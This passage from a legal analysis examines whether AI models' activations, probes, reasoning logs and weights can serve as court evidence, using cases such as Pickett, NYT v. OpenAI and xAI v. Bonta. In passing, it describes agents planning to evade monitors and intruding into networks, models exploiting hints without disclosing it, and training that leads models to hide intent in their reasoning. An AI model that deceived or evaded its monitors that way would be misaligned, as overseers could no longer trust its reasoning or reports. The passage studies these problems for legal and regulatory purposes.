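The auditor cited about ten pieces of evidence per report when it had internal readings, instead of four. It cited almost as many when the readings came from a different passage. In 39 of those 60 control reports, it reached a largely correct conclusion but badly misused the irrelevant readings, and it warned that the evidence was weak in only three of the 39. The auditor evidently based its conclusions on the passage and added the citations without relying on them.

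The experiment provides little evidence about whether the readings were accurate. The passage contained the answers, so a second model's activations could not add much, and both models were small. A human expert might also have noticed the mismatch. But Yoo identifies a danger for courts and regulators, since a correct conclusion can make irrelevant internal evidence look sound. The control is easy to copy. An expert who relies on activation readings could give a colleague readings from an unrelated case and see whether the colleague writes the same report. If so, the readings contributed nothing, and the expert has not met Rule 702's requirement that she apply her method reliably to the facts.

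Another check in the study shows how little of a reading may survive a causal test. Yoo swapped activations between runs to find which parts of the second model determined its answers to simple questions about whether a rule was mandatory. Swaps at two neighbouring layers had a measurable effect, but only at the last token. The effect disappeared when the question was introduced differently, and swaps had no reliable effect anywhere for questions about which body had authority.

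### Applying the *Daubert* factors

No court has assessed a model's internal states this way. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, and the table includes Laken's scan for comparison. The ratings depend on the claim someone wants to prove, so the table lists claims instead of files.

| Claim | Testing | Peer review | Error rate and standards | General acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
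| fMRI: "he was truthful" | Laboratory only | Some | Unknown in real use | No |
| Weights: "this is the same file" | Strong | Strong | Tiny error rate, published standards | Yes |
| Activations: "the model computed these numbers" | Strong, by repeating the run | Little needed | Small differences between machines | Yes |
| Chain-of-thought: "this is why it answered" | Good, with planted causes | Growing | Varies widely, no common test | Disputed |
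| Probe: "the model registered this fact" | Good, on labelled examples | Growing | Measurable, but often unknown for the case at hand | As a research tool |
| Autoencoder label: "this feature means concealment" | Partial | Growing | No agreed rate | As a research tool |
| Oracle: "the model was thinking about detection" | Partial | Early | No agreed rate | No |

The weights and activations score well because the claims made for them are modest. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, and a repeated run shows what the model computes. Neither shows what the numbers mean, and difficulties begin when somebody interprets them.

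AI evidence has a better chance than brain scans of eventually meeting the *Daubert* standard. An examiner can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail, and plant a known secret to see whether a tool finds it. Nobody could do that with Semrau, whose condition changed between scans because he rested. Laboratory results may still not carry over to real cases, however, because a planted secret may be easier to detect than a disposition the model acquired in training. A judge should ask for tests of the same model on tasks like the disputed one, run by someone who didn't know the right answers.

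### Leads and proof

*Daubert* governs what a party may present at trial, not what a regulator may read when deciding what to investigate. In civil lawsuits, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also allows discovery of relevant information even if it would be inadmissible. A developer therefore can't refuse access merely because activation readings are unreliable. Their unreliability can even be a reason to allow access, since outsiders can't measure a tool's error rate on a model they can't examine.

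A reading used only as an investigative lead needs the least proof of reliability, because a false lead wastes only the time spent checking it. In *Selvi*, the court let police use volunteers' brain tests this way. A reasoning log can serve the same purpose even if it doesn't accurately reflect the model's reasoning. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used reasoning logs in its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

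A court should require more evidence when a finding would otherwise rest on a log or reading alone. To find that the loan model discriminated, it should want to see the refusal change when the examiner changes only the applicant's origin. A probe score could help explain that result but would be a poor substitute for it. A bank would also find it much harder to dispute fifty paired applications than to dispute the probe.

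The hardest claim to prove is that a model "intended" to deceive someone. Semrau's scans could not show what he had believed years before, and an examiner who questions a model after an incident, or runs it again, has a similar problem. Activations recorded at the time, or recreated exactly, avoid this problem but don't prove intent on their own. The examiner would have to show that the model represented the truth, that it represented the false statement's likely effect on the reader, and that its representation of this effect caused it to make the statement. Showing all three would take evidence from more than one kind of test.

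Courts can often avoid the question because the defendant will be a company or a person, and most claims depend on what they knew, what they did and whether they took reasonable care. A log in which the agent repeatedly plans to evade its monitor is strong evidence that anyone who read it was warned, whether or not the words describe the agent's real computation. If the lawyers say the agent "wanted" to escape, the judge should ask what legal element that is supposed to prove. A jury may well give such language more weight than the underlying tests justify, a risk that Rule 403 exists to limit.

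### When disclosure changes the evidence

A duty to disclose reasoning could make the reasoning less useful. If regulators read logs and penalise companies for alarming passages, the companies have a reason to train models to write less alarming ones. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a chain-of-thought pressures a model to hide bad intentions without changing its behaviour. The regulator would then see cleaner logs and might conclude that the model had become safer. Whatever the faults of Laken's scanner, Semrau's brain had not been trained for years to pass it, as a model could be trained to pass a review of its logs.

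This is a reason to regulate training as well as disclosure. A rule could forbid developers from training models on how their reasoning looks, or allow it only if they report it. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Shah and Dragan to scrutinise training practices for incentives towards opaque reasoning, and to require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning does not make a model harder to monitor. They also recommend publishing faithfulness scores from before and after the later stages of training, which would help show whether those stages made the reasoning less faithful.

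Outsiders would find enforcement difficult. As Davies and Bearman acknowledge, they often cannot verify what pressures training put on a model's reasoning, and developers regard the details as commercially sensitive. But a regulator with a subpoena can demand the training records and question the engineers who wrote them. Regulators could also weaken the incentive by penalising only what an agent did or what its developer ignored, and never an ugly sentence in a log by itself.

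A ban would not preserve all the evidence. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded only the final answer in training, models learned to exploit hints and mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time, even though the training did not target the appearance of the reasoning. A model can also need less written reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra does for many tasks. OpenAI disclosed that model's decline in monitorability, drew heavy criticism for it and released the model anyway, so a duty to report may document the loss of this evidence without preventing it.

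## State v. Pickett and The New York Times v. OpenAI: secrecy claims when a court orders disclosure

A developer that cannot plead self-incrimination will usually object that its model's internal states are trade secrets, but this does not give it a right to refuse disclosure in American courts. The Supreme Court recognised in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that trade secrets have no absolute privilege, and Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order disclosure on restricted terms.

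The company has to show that the material is secret and that disclosure would harm it. The other side must then show that the material is relevant and necessary to its case. If the judge finds that this need outweighs the harm, the judge usually issues a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. A typical order lets outside lawyers and experts see the material but not the opponent's own engineers, and it may confine source code to a computer with no internet connection. State procedures differ in detail. Under California's *Evidence Code section 1061*, the owner of a secret who wants protection in a criminal case must file a sworn statement that identifies the secret without revealing it. A protective order also largely avoids the constitutional question in *xAI v. Bonta* of whether a state can make a company publish its secrets.

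Judges have a lot of discretion when they weigh the need for disclosure against the harm it could cause. Appeals courts in California and New Jersey reached opposite results on requests for the source code of the same DNA program.

### The ski mask and the source code

On the night of 16 April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a crowd. The shots killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. The officers arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby, and police found two guns and a ski mask along the routes the men had run. The DNA on the guns did not meet the criteria for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh. Its program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to the mask and one of the guns.

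TrueAllele produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the data would be 1,000 times more probable if Pickett had contributed DNA to the sample than if an unrelated person had. The program has to allow for contaminating DNA and for DNA the test missed, so the ratio depends on many choices its programmers made. Nobody can check one ratio against the truth, because there is only one sample and nobody knows for certain who left it.

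Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for the prosecution at a hearing on whether scientists generally accept the method. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the program's source code and development records. Perlin replied that the code had about 170,000 lines and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. He also said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that the code would be valuable to them.

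Cybergenetics did offer an inspection. The two sides could not agree on the terms.

| Term | Cybergenetics' offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | None specified; a stand-alone computer from the company |
| Notes | Handwritten only, with no phone or internet | Notes, screenshots and extracts for the expert's report |
| Running the code | Not possible | Allowed, with the necessary software |
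| Breach | Automatic $1 million fine | Civil and criminal sanctions |
| Experts with an interest in competing software | Barred | Barred |

Both drafts excluded competitors, which is the most important protection for a trade secret. Most of the company's other terms made the inspection less useful and did little more to keep the code from a rival.

The trial judge refused the defence's request in June 2020. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court reversed that decision. It held that when the prosecution relies on an expert who uses novel software of this kind, the defendant may examine the source code and its supporting records under a protective order, provided he shows a particular need. A judge deciding whether he has shown it should consider:

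- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including what experts say in support of it
- how specific the request is
- how a court could protect the company's intellectual property
- anything else particular to the case.

Pickett met this test largely because of his expert, Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had reviewed the code of two competing programs. Adams explained in 24 pages what he wanted to examine and why he needed to run the code as well as read it. The prosecution had weakened its position by offering limited access, which showed that it objected mainly to the terms of access. On appeal, the state's Attorney General conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution's case.

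### What the FST code contained

Adams had reviewed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a DNA program that New York City's chief medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. The office fought to keep the source code secret until a federal judge ordered its disclosure. The review found a function that no publication or validation document mentioned. DNA programs compare samples at several locations on the genome, and this function dropped a location from the calculation, without telling the user, if the frequencies of the variants there added up to more than 0.97. According to the Appellate Division, this made the program overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

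A simplified calculation shows how dropping a location can do that. Suppose a program finds a ratio of 2 at each of ten locations, which multiply to 1,024. An eleventh location has a ratio of 0.5, which points away from the defendant and should reduce the total to 512. If the program silently drops that location, it will report 1,024, and nobody who reads the published method will know that it is missing.

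The prosecution's best reply was that ordinary testing had found a coding error in STRmix, another competitor, before anyone outside the company read the code. The error had affected 60 criminal cases. The court accepted this reply. But FST had also passed validation studies, and outsiders found its fault only when they read the code.

The court was also unimpressed by the studies of TrueAllele. Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both had conducted all 36. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. None had examined whether the code correctly carried out the method. According to one organisation that filed a brief supporting Pickett, the version used in his case was also newer than every study.

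*Pickett* applies most directly to the ordinary software around an AI model. The bank's system might reject applicants from certain postcodes before their files reach the model, and an expert could find that rule by reading the code, as Adams did with FST. The expert could not read a language model's weights that way, so an order that only let her look at the weights file would be nearly useless. Adams objected that the company's terms did not let him execute the code, and that objection would be even stronger for weights.

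The court also noted that the prosecution would have an equal claim to the code if a defendant relied on TrueAllele to show his innocence. A developer that offers an activation reading in its own defence should expect the same treatment.

### Why most courts refused

In 2012 California prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder, according to the opinion in Open Casebook's *Trustworthiness & Transparency*. TrueAllele again supplied the main evidence. Tashea's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* reports that the trial judge let the defence examine the source code under a protective order. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015).

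The court concluded that the defence had not shown a particular need for the code, because its expert already understood how the program worked. She could read the program's patents and published articles, and other scientists had validated it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, object that a description of a method fits many possible programs, including some with faults. FST supports their objection, because the published description of its method was accurate but did not mention the dropped locations.

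New Jersey and California applied similar legal tests based on general scientific acceptance, so the law alone does not explain the different outcomes. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which a party contested access to TrueAllele's source code. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them, under several standards of evidence. Many of these rulings relied on earlier ones. In 2012, a Pennsylvania court accepted that scientists could validate the program without its source code. It cited two studies without mentioning that Perlin had worked on both. Later courts cited that decision, and the New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards".

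Cen and colleagues describe a circular problem, the "privatization of proof," in which a company can demand that its opponent justify a request for evidence while the company holds the information needed to justify it. Pickett escaped this partly by luck, because courts had already opened two similar programs to review and reviewers had found faults in both. The first litigant to ask for activations will have no earlier case to rely on. Her expert could instead cite experiments on models whose weights are public, such as Young's on how often a chain-of-thought omits the hint that changed an answer. Those would at least show that the log alone may be incomplete.

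Defendants have fared no better when judges used software at sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after COMPAS, a commercial program, rated him as likely to reoffend. The company that made COMPAS would not reveal how the program weighted the factors. The state's Supreme Court held that Loomis had received due process because he could see his own answers and scores and challenge their accuracy. It required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that nobody had validated it on people in Wisconsin. The warning gives judges a reason to doubt a score, but it doesn't help defendants show that the score is wrong.

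A court can also leave a trade secret undisclosed and stop the party relying on it from using the result. Houston's schools used a private company's secret formula to decide which teachers to dismiss. The teachers' expert saw part of the code under a protective order but still could not reproduce the scores, because each teacher's score depended on everybody else's. In 2017 a federal judge said the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The schools then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify. This remedy works well against a government body or a bank that wants to rely on a model's answer, but it does not help the victim of an AI agent's intrusion, who needs the evidence to win and has nothing to exclude.

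### Two machines and some lost searches

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train their models. Other news organisations later joined. OpenAI withheld the composition of its training data on commercial grounds but agreed to let the newspapers search the data on two isolated machines it controlled. This arrangement is close to what Adams wanted in *Pickett*, since the newspapers' experts could run their own programs while the data stayed with OpenAI.

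The newspapers spent more than 150 hours searching. On 14 November 2024 their programs and results disappeared from one of the machines. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machines. Much of the data could be recovered, but its folder structure and file names could not, so the newspapers could no longer tell where OpenAI had used their articles.

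The newspapers then asked OpenAI to do the work and sent it almost 500 million requests for admission, each a request to admit or deny a fact. OpenAI objected that answering them would be unreasonably burdensome. The parties eventually agreed that OpenAI would search for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. Cen and colleagues point out that these searches could miss articles that another website had paraphrased or quoted briefly.

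In July 2026 the newspapers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for misconduct in discovery. They accused it of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The newspapers relied on an employee's testimony, which they said contradicted the company's earlier statements (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI did not immediately comment. It is unclear whether the judge has ruled.

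If the accusation about the search tools is true, the newspapers spent those 150 hours building a worse version of tools OpenAI already had. Even if it is false, the dispute shows a weakness in secure inspection, because the company controls the machines and knows which tools exist. An inspection order should therefore require the company to list its relevant tools under oath and to let experts keep encrypted copies of their own work. For activations, that list should include any probes the developer has already trained. Otherwise, an examiner could spend months rebuilding a probe for "foreign-born" that the developer had used since the model's release.

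Federal courts can also penalise a party for losing electronic evidence it should have preserved. Under Rule 37, they can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost material was unfavourable, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. A developer has not lost activations it never recorded, but if it deletes the only copy of a retired model's weights during a lawsuit, it may have lost the means of recreating that model's activations.

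### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, to see how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" to protect conversations with chatbots, but no such privilege exists in American law. The broad preservation duty ended in September.

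The parties next disputed how much of a sample of 20 million conversations OpenAI had to produce. OpenAI had proposed the sample but objected to giving the newspapers all of it, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. It wanted to run searches itself and produce only the matches. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. She refused to reconsider in December 2025, and Stein affirmed her decision in January 2026.

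The privacy objection failed for several reasons. The logs were relevant even when they contained no copied articles, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held. OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would limit who could read the rest. Stein also rejected a comparison with secret wiretaps, because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. He held that a judge does not have to choose the least intrusive form of discovery if the one she chooses is reasonable.

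On this reasoning, privacy is one consideration in deciding how much to disclose, much as trade secrecy was in *Pickett*. The reasoning is persuasive for chat logs, although what people write can still identify them after their names are removed. It would be less persuasive for activations, because deleting names from a log does not remove them from the activations recorded during the original conversation.

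The burden would also be far greater. If each of the 20 million conversations were 2,000 tokens long, the 80-layer model from the earlier example would produce 2.6 gigabytes of activations per conversation, or 52 petabytes in total. A court would almost certainly find that disproportionate. It might well accept a request for 200 conversations, which would take about half a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

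### Publishing a user's chats

Giving logs to an opponent under a protective order does not make them public. But the public generally has a right to see what the parties file in court, and a party that wants to keep an important filing secret must usually show compelling reasons. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California applied that standard to the ChatGPT logs of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February.

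Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, which banned one of Van Rootselaar's accounts in June 2025 but did not alert the police. She opened another account. OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep her ChatGPT logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and ordered their release on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She called a "blanket" request particularly inappropriate because the press had already published much of the material. She allowed narrow redactions, including of advice on making weapons. She refused to let sexual content be redacted just because the user had identified herself as a minor, since ChatGPT's responses to such a user are a central issue in the lawsuits.

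OpenAI raised three legal objections, and none succeeded. It cited the continuing police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy. It referred to British Columbia's privacy law, but nobody from the province had claimed a privacy interest, and the provincial government wanted the logs released. It also relied on the Stored Communications Act, which prohibits some companies from disclosing their users' messages, but did not show that the act covers ChatGPT. Courts have generally read the act to stop civil litigants from obtaining the contents of messages from an email provider. Corley's decision does not bind other judges, and if one ruled that the act covers chatbots, litigants in lawsuits like this one could not obtain much of the evidence.

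In October, OpenAI also challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

Corley counted it against OpenAI that no individual had claimed privacy, but in the copyright case Wang had refused to let a ChatGPT user join the case to object. Most users will never hear that a court is discussing their conversations. A judge who doubts a company's motives for invoking its users' privacy could appoint an independent lawyer to argue for the users.

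Courts accept real trade secrets as a reason to keep a filing sealed, so a developer could probably keep its weights out of the public file. It would have more trouble sealing a line from a chain-of-thought that an expert quotes to show why an agent broke into a network. After *Tumbler Ridge*, a developer should expect to justify secrecy passage by passage.

### What courts have not yet opened

The OpenAI copyright orders cover chat logs and training data. A log of messages between a user and ChatGPT may not include the reasoning that OpenAI hides from the user, and it does not include activations or weights. Cen and colleagues list the evidence that parties requested and obtained in 13 disputes or groups of disputes, and none of the requests mentions activations or a chain-of-thought. A court may still have ordered their disclosure, because, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge, many discovery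 orders are hard to find in court files.

In one of those cases, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a court did order a party to hand over a model's weights. Idaho used a statistical formula to set budgets for the care of people with developmental disabilities, and cut many of those budgets without explanation. The plaintiffs obtained the formula's weights, its training data, and each person's inputs and results. Unlike a large language model, the formula had few enough weights for an expert to read, and its developer was the state, which had no competitors to fear.

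What a plaintiff has to prove also affects what evidence she can get. Families sued UnitedHealth, an insurer, for allegedly letting an algorithm make decisions that its policies said doctors would make. The court allowed them documents on how the company designed and used the algorithm but refused them the source code and data. This makes sense because the claim was about who made the decisions, and the code would add little on that point. A lawsuit over an agent's intrusion could take a similar course. If the question is whether the company ignored warnings, its emails, alerts and reasoning logs will usually be better evidence than activations.

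A party that holds evidence may also overstate the burden of producing it. Michigan ran an automated system that accused unemployed people of fraud, and a state audit of more than 22,000 of its findings found no fraud in 93 per cent of them. In a lawsuit over the system, the state's unemployment agency proposed to produce claimants' records by opening them screen by screen, printing each page and scanning it. Lawyers for the defendants, who included the private contractors that had built the system, said a single database query would be enough. The judge wanted to hear from technical staff before deciding what was possible, but would not let the agency define the job in the most burdensome way. If a developer says that recording activations is impossible, a court should likewise ask technical staff what is possible and whether there is a less burdensome method.

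### A test for access, and whether one kind can replace another

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test to make these decisions more consistent. The test relies on their claim that different kinds of access are often interchangeable. A litigant who cannot inspect a model might learn as much from detailed documentation, many queries and enough computing power to analyse the answers. The two sides can then negotiate how to answer a question instead of disputing access to a single file.

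Step 1 compares what the two sides have. The request fails if the requesting party could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the other side has.

Step 2 asks whether the benefit of the access is high enough for its risk. The baseline is the minimum access that would reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request passes if:

requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk

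The benefit is roughly what the requesting party would have to spend to get equivalent access. The risk is the other side's possible loss multiplied by the probability of that loss.

Under Step 3, the company may propose a less sensitive alternative, such as inspection on its own machines. The alternative must be just as useful for proving the disputed point and must not lower the ratio from Step 2. The company may even accept an adverse inference, which lets the jury assume the withheld evidence would have hurt the company.

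Suppose the bank in the loan example were American, and the applicant sued it, claiming it refused her because she was born abroad. She asks for activations from 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in birthplace. She passes Step 1 because she has only a letter, while the developer could run the pairs and see whether birthplace matters. If the developer is not a defendant, a court will protect it somewhat more from the burden of complying.

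The baseline in Step 2 is black-box access to the model with the bank's own instructions, plus a sample of applications without names. The dollar figures below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: queries and sample applications | $200,000 | $10,000 | 20 |
| Copies of the activations | $600,000 | $100,000 | 6 |
| Activations on the developer's machines, readings only to leave | $500,000 | $20,000 | 25 |
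| A copy of the weights | $100 million | $50 million | 2 |

Only the supervised recording passes. Copies fail because a leak could expose applicants' data or help a rival imitate the model. The weights also fail, as Cen and colleagues expect them to in their example of a publisher suing over copied articles.

However, the result for the weights depends heavily on guesswork about a leak, which the table assumes would cost the developer $5 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, the risk would fall to $5 million, the ratio would rise to 20, and the request would pass. The definition of benefit is part of the problem. Weights are expensive to replicate, so the formula gives them a large benefit whether or not they would help this applicant. The article measures benefit this way because nobody can know in advance how far the access will help to prove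 the claim, but judges already have to estimate that when they decide whether a request is proportionate.

The baseline can also produce odd results. If the developer made black-box access almost safe, with a risk of only $1,000, the baseline ratio would rise to 200 and the supervised recording would fail, even though the recording itself had not changed. A judge should therefore use Step 2 to organise the arguments, not to decide the case by arithmetic.

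Sampling would give her better information. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employee suing for discrimination wanted emails that her employer, a bank, had stored on backup tapes. The judge had the bank restore a few tapes to see what they contained before deciding about the rest, and later made the employee pay part of the cost. A court could likewise order activations for 20 pairs of applications first, and extend the order only if they revealed something that the model's answers did not.

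In Step 3, the developer would probably offer the baseline access instead of activations. The court should accept that offer for this claim, because the paired applications would prove discrimination more directly than activation readings would.

That substitution would fail in other cases. Queries cannot reproduce a one-time intrusion, and they may mislead if a model recognises test applications and treats them differently. FST's documentation and validation studies did not replace its code. Stored activations are easier to replace, since anyone with the weights and a complete log can recreate them, but the weights and log are more sensitive than the activations. Cen and colleagues argue for interchangeability from examples, while METR's 2026 investigations provide some measured comparisons.

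Activations are hardest to replace with other evidence when the developer's own defense relies on them. Suppose its monitoring system flagged an agent for concealment, an engineer let the agent continue, and the agent broke into a victim's network. The alert is an ordinary company record, so the victim can obtain it without access to the activations. But if the developer replies that the monitor misread the activations, the victim needs them to test that explanation. The developer should not be able to rely on its own expert's reading of the activations while withholding them. If it still considers them too sensitive to disclose, even for inspection on its own machines, it could accept an adverse inference, which would allow the jury to assume that the alert was right.

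## xAI v. Bonta: whether forced disclosure takes property or compels speech

A protective order lets a company's opponent see a secret while keeping it from competitors, but a law that requires publication reveals it to competitors too. American AI developers have two main constitutional arguments against such laws: that destroying a secret takes their property without payment, and that making them publish information compels them to speak. Elon Musk's company xAI makes both in *xAI v. Bonta*, a challenge to a California law about training data. The law does not cover internal states, but the outcome will affect whether a state government can make developers publish reasoning logs or weights.

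### What AB 2013 makes developers publish

Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including who owns the datasets or where they came from, roughly how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer cleaned them and why. CAIDP, which supports the law, notes in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that developers do not have to publish weights or source code.

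The law covers models released since 2022. Hattingh (2026) notes in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that it has no exception for trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that the law does not say how detailed the summary must be. The law also has no enforcement clause, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair competition.

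xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, xAI compares its secrets to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters say it requires only an ingredient label.

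The summaries published so far seem to describe training data only in general terms. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary lists broad groups such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. An illustrator could not learn from that summary whether OpenAI had trained a model on her drawings. xAI posted its own short summary the day after it sued. It said the summary revealed no trade secrets, but it feared that California would demand more.

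### Why the judge left the law in force

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, it first had to show that it was likely to win. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court in Los Angeles, refused. He accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and could therefore sue, but found that it had not shown that any of its three claims was likely to succeed.

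The property claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified a secret that the law would make it reveal. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap, but argued that the differences matter to competitors. However, xAI did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but objected to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI could still fix this by describing its methods to the judge under seal.

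xAI also argued that the law was too vague, since it does not define "dataset" and its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal replied that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint with ease, and that an incomplete list still gives a company guidance.

xAI came closest on its speech claim, where Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that it would eventually win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

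### When destroying a secret takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay the owner when it takes private property for public use, such as land for a road. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can also be property for this purpose.

Monsanto could not sell its pesticides without registering them with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To do so, it had to submit research on their safety and environmental effects, which it said had cost more than $23 million. The EPA could use this research when it considered competitors' applications, and a 1978 amendment let it publish much of the safety data. Monsanto sued, and the Court gave different answers depending on when the company had submitted the data:

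- Before October 1972, the pesticide statute promised no secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and could not claim a taking.
- From 1972 to 1978, the statute promised to protect data that a company marked as trade secrets. If the EPA broke that promise by publishing the data or using them for a competitor, it would take Monsanto's property.
- After the 1978 amendment, companies knew in advance how the EPA could use and publish their data. Monsanto could not complain of a taking if it still chose to apply.

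Even for the middle period, the Court refused to block the statute, because Monsanto had a way to get paid. A competitor who relied on Monsanto's data had to offer compensation, and an arbitrator would settle any dispute about the amount. If the compensation fell short, Monsanto could sue the federal government for the rest.

In a footnote in *Monsanto*, the Court said that if published research shows a pesticide is harmful and customers stop buying it, the company's loss cannot be the taking of a trade secret, because the loss doesn't come from a competitor learning the secret. An AI developer therefore has no property claim on the ground that publication would make its model look dangerous.

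*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) finds only one case in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law requiring them to give the state each brand's ingredient list, which the state could then publish. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the companies, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about why.

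One judge applied the total-loss rule, under which a regulation takes property if it removes all economically beneficial use of it. He reasoned that a published formula is no longer a secret, so its owner has nothing left to protect. The other thought that this rule applied only to land. He used the more flexible test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), in which the Supreme Court had let the city stop a railway company from building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. It has three factors:

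- how much economic value the owner loses
- whether the regulation upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner based its investment
- the character of the government's action, including how much it resembles an outright seizure.

The Massachusetts law failed this test too. The choice between the tests still matters because the total-loss rule would make a state pay whenever it published a real trade secret, however good its reasons, while *Penn Central* lets a court consider those reasons. Only one judge voted for the total-loss theory, so it was not the court's holding, and Hattingh knows of no party that has won a trade-secret case on it.

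xAI argues under *Penn Central* that it invested in its data with no reason to expect this kind of law. Hattingh answers that California already makes companies disclose the chemicals in products such as cleaners and cookware. He adds that AI regulation was so new when xAI invested that the company could not reasonably have assumed none would follow. That answer is convincing for broad summaries but would be less so for weights, which no American law has ever made a developer publish.

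### When a required disclosure compels speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies say things. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts use.

| Standard | Where courts apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
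| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

A case can depend on which standard the judge picks, because laws rarely survive strict scrutiny but usually survive the lenient standard from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In that case, an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients harmed by a contraceptive device would owe no legal fees if they lost. They could still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this in the advertisement.

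*X Corp. v. Bonta*, a separate lawsuit by the Musk company that runs the social network X, shows a limit of *Zauderer*. A California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. A judge in the Eastern District of California refused to block the law in 2023, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and reversed in 2024. The court suggested that California could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies, but the law also required them to address politically divisive subjects in categories the state had chosen.

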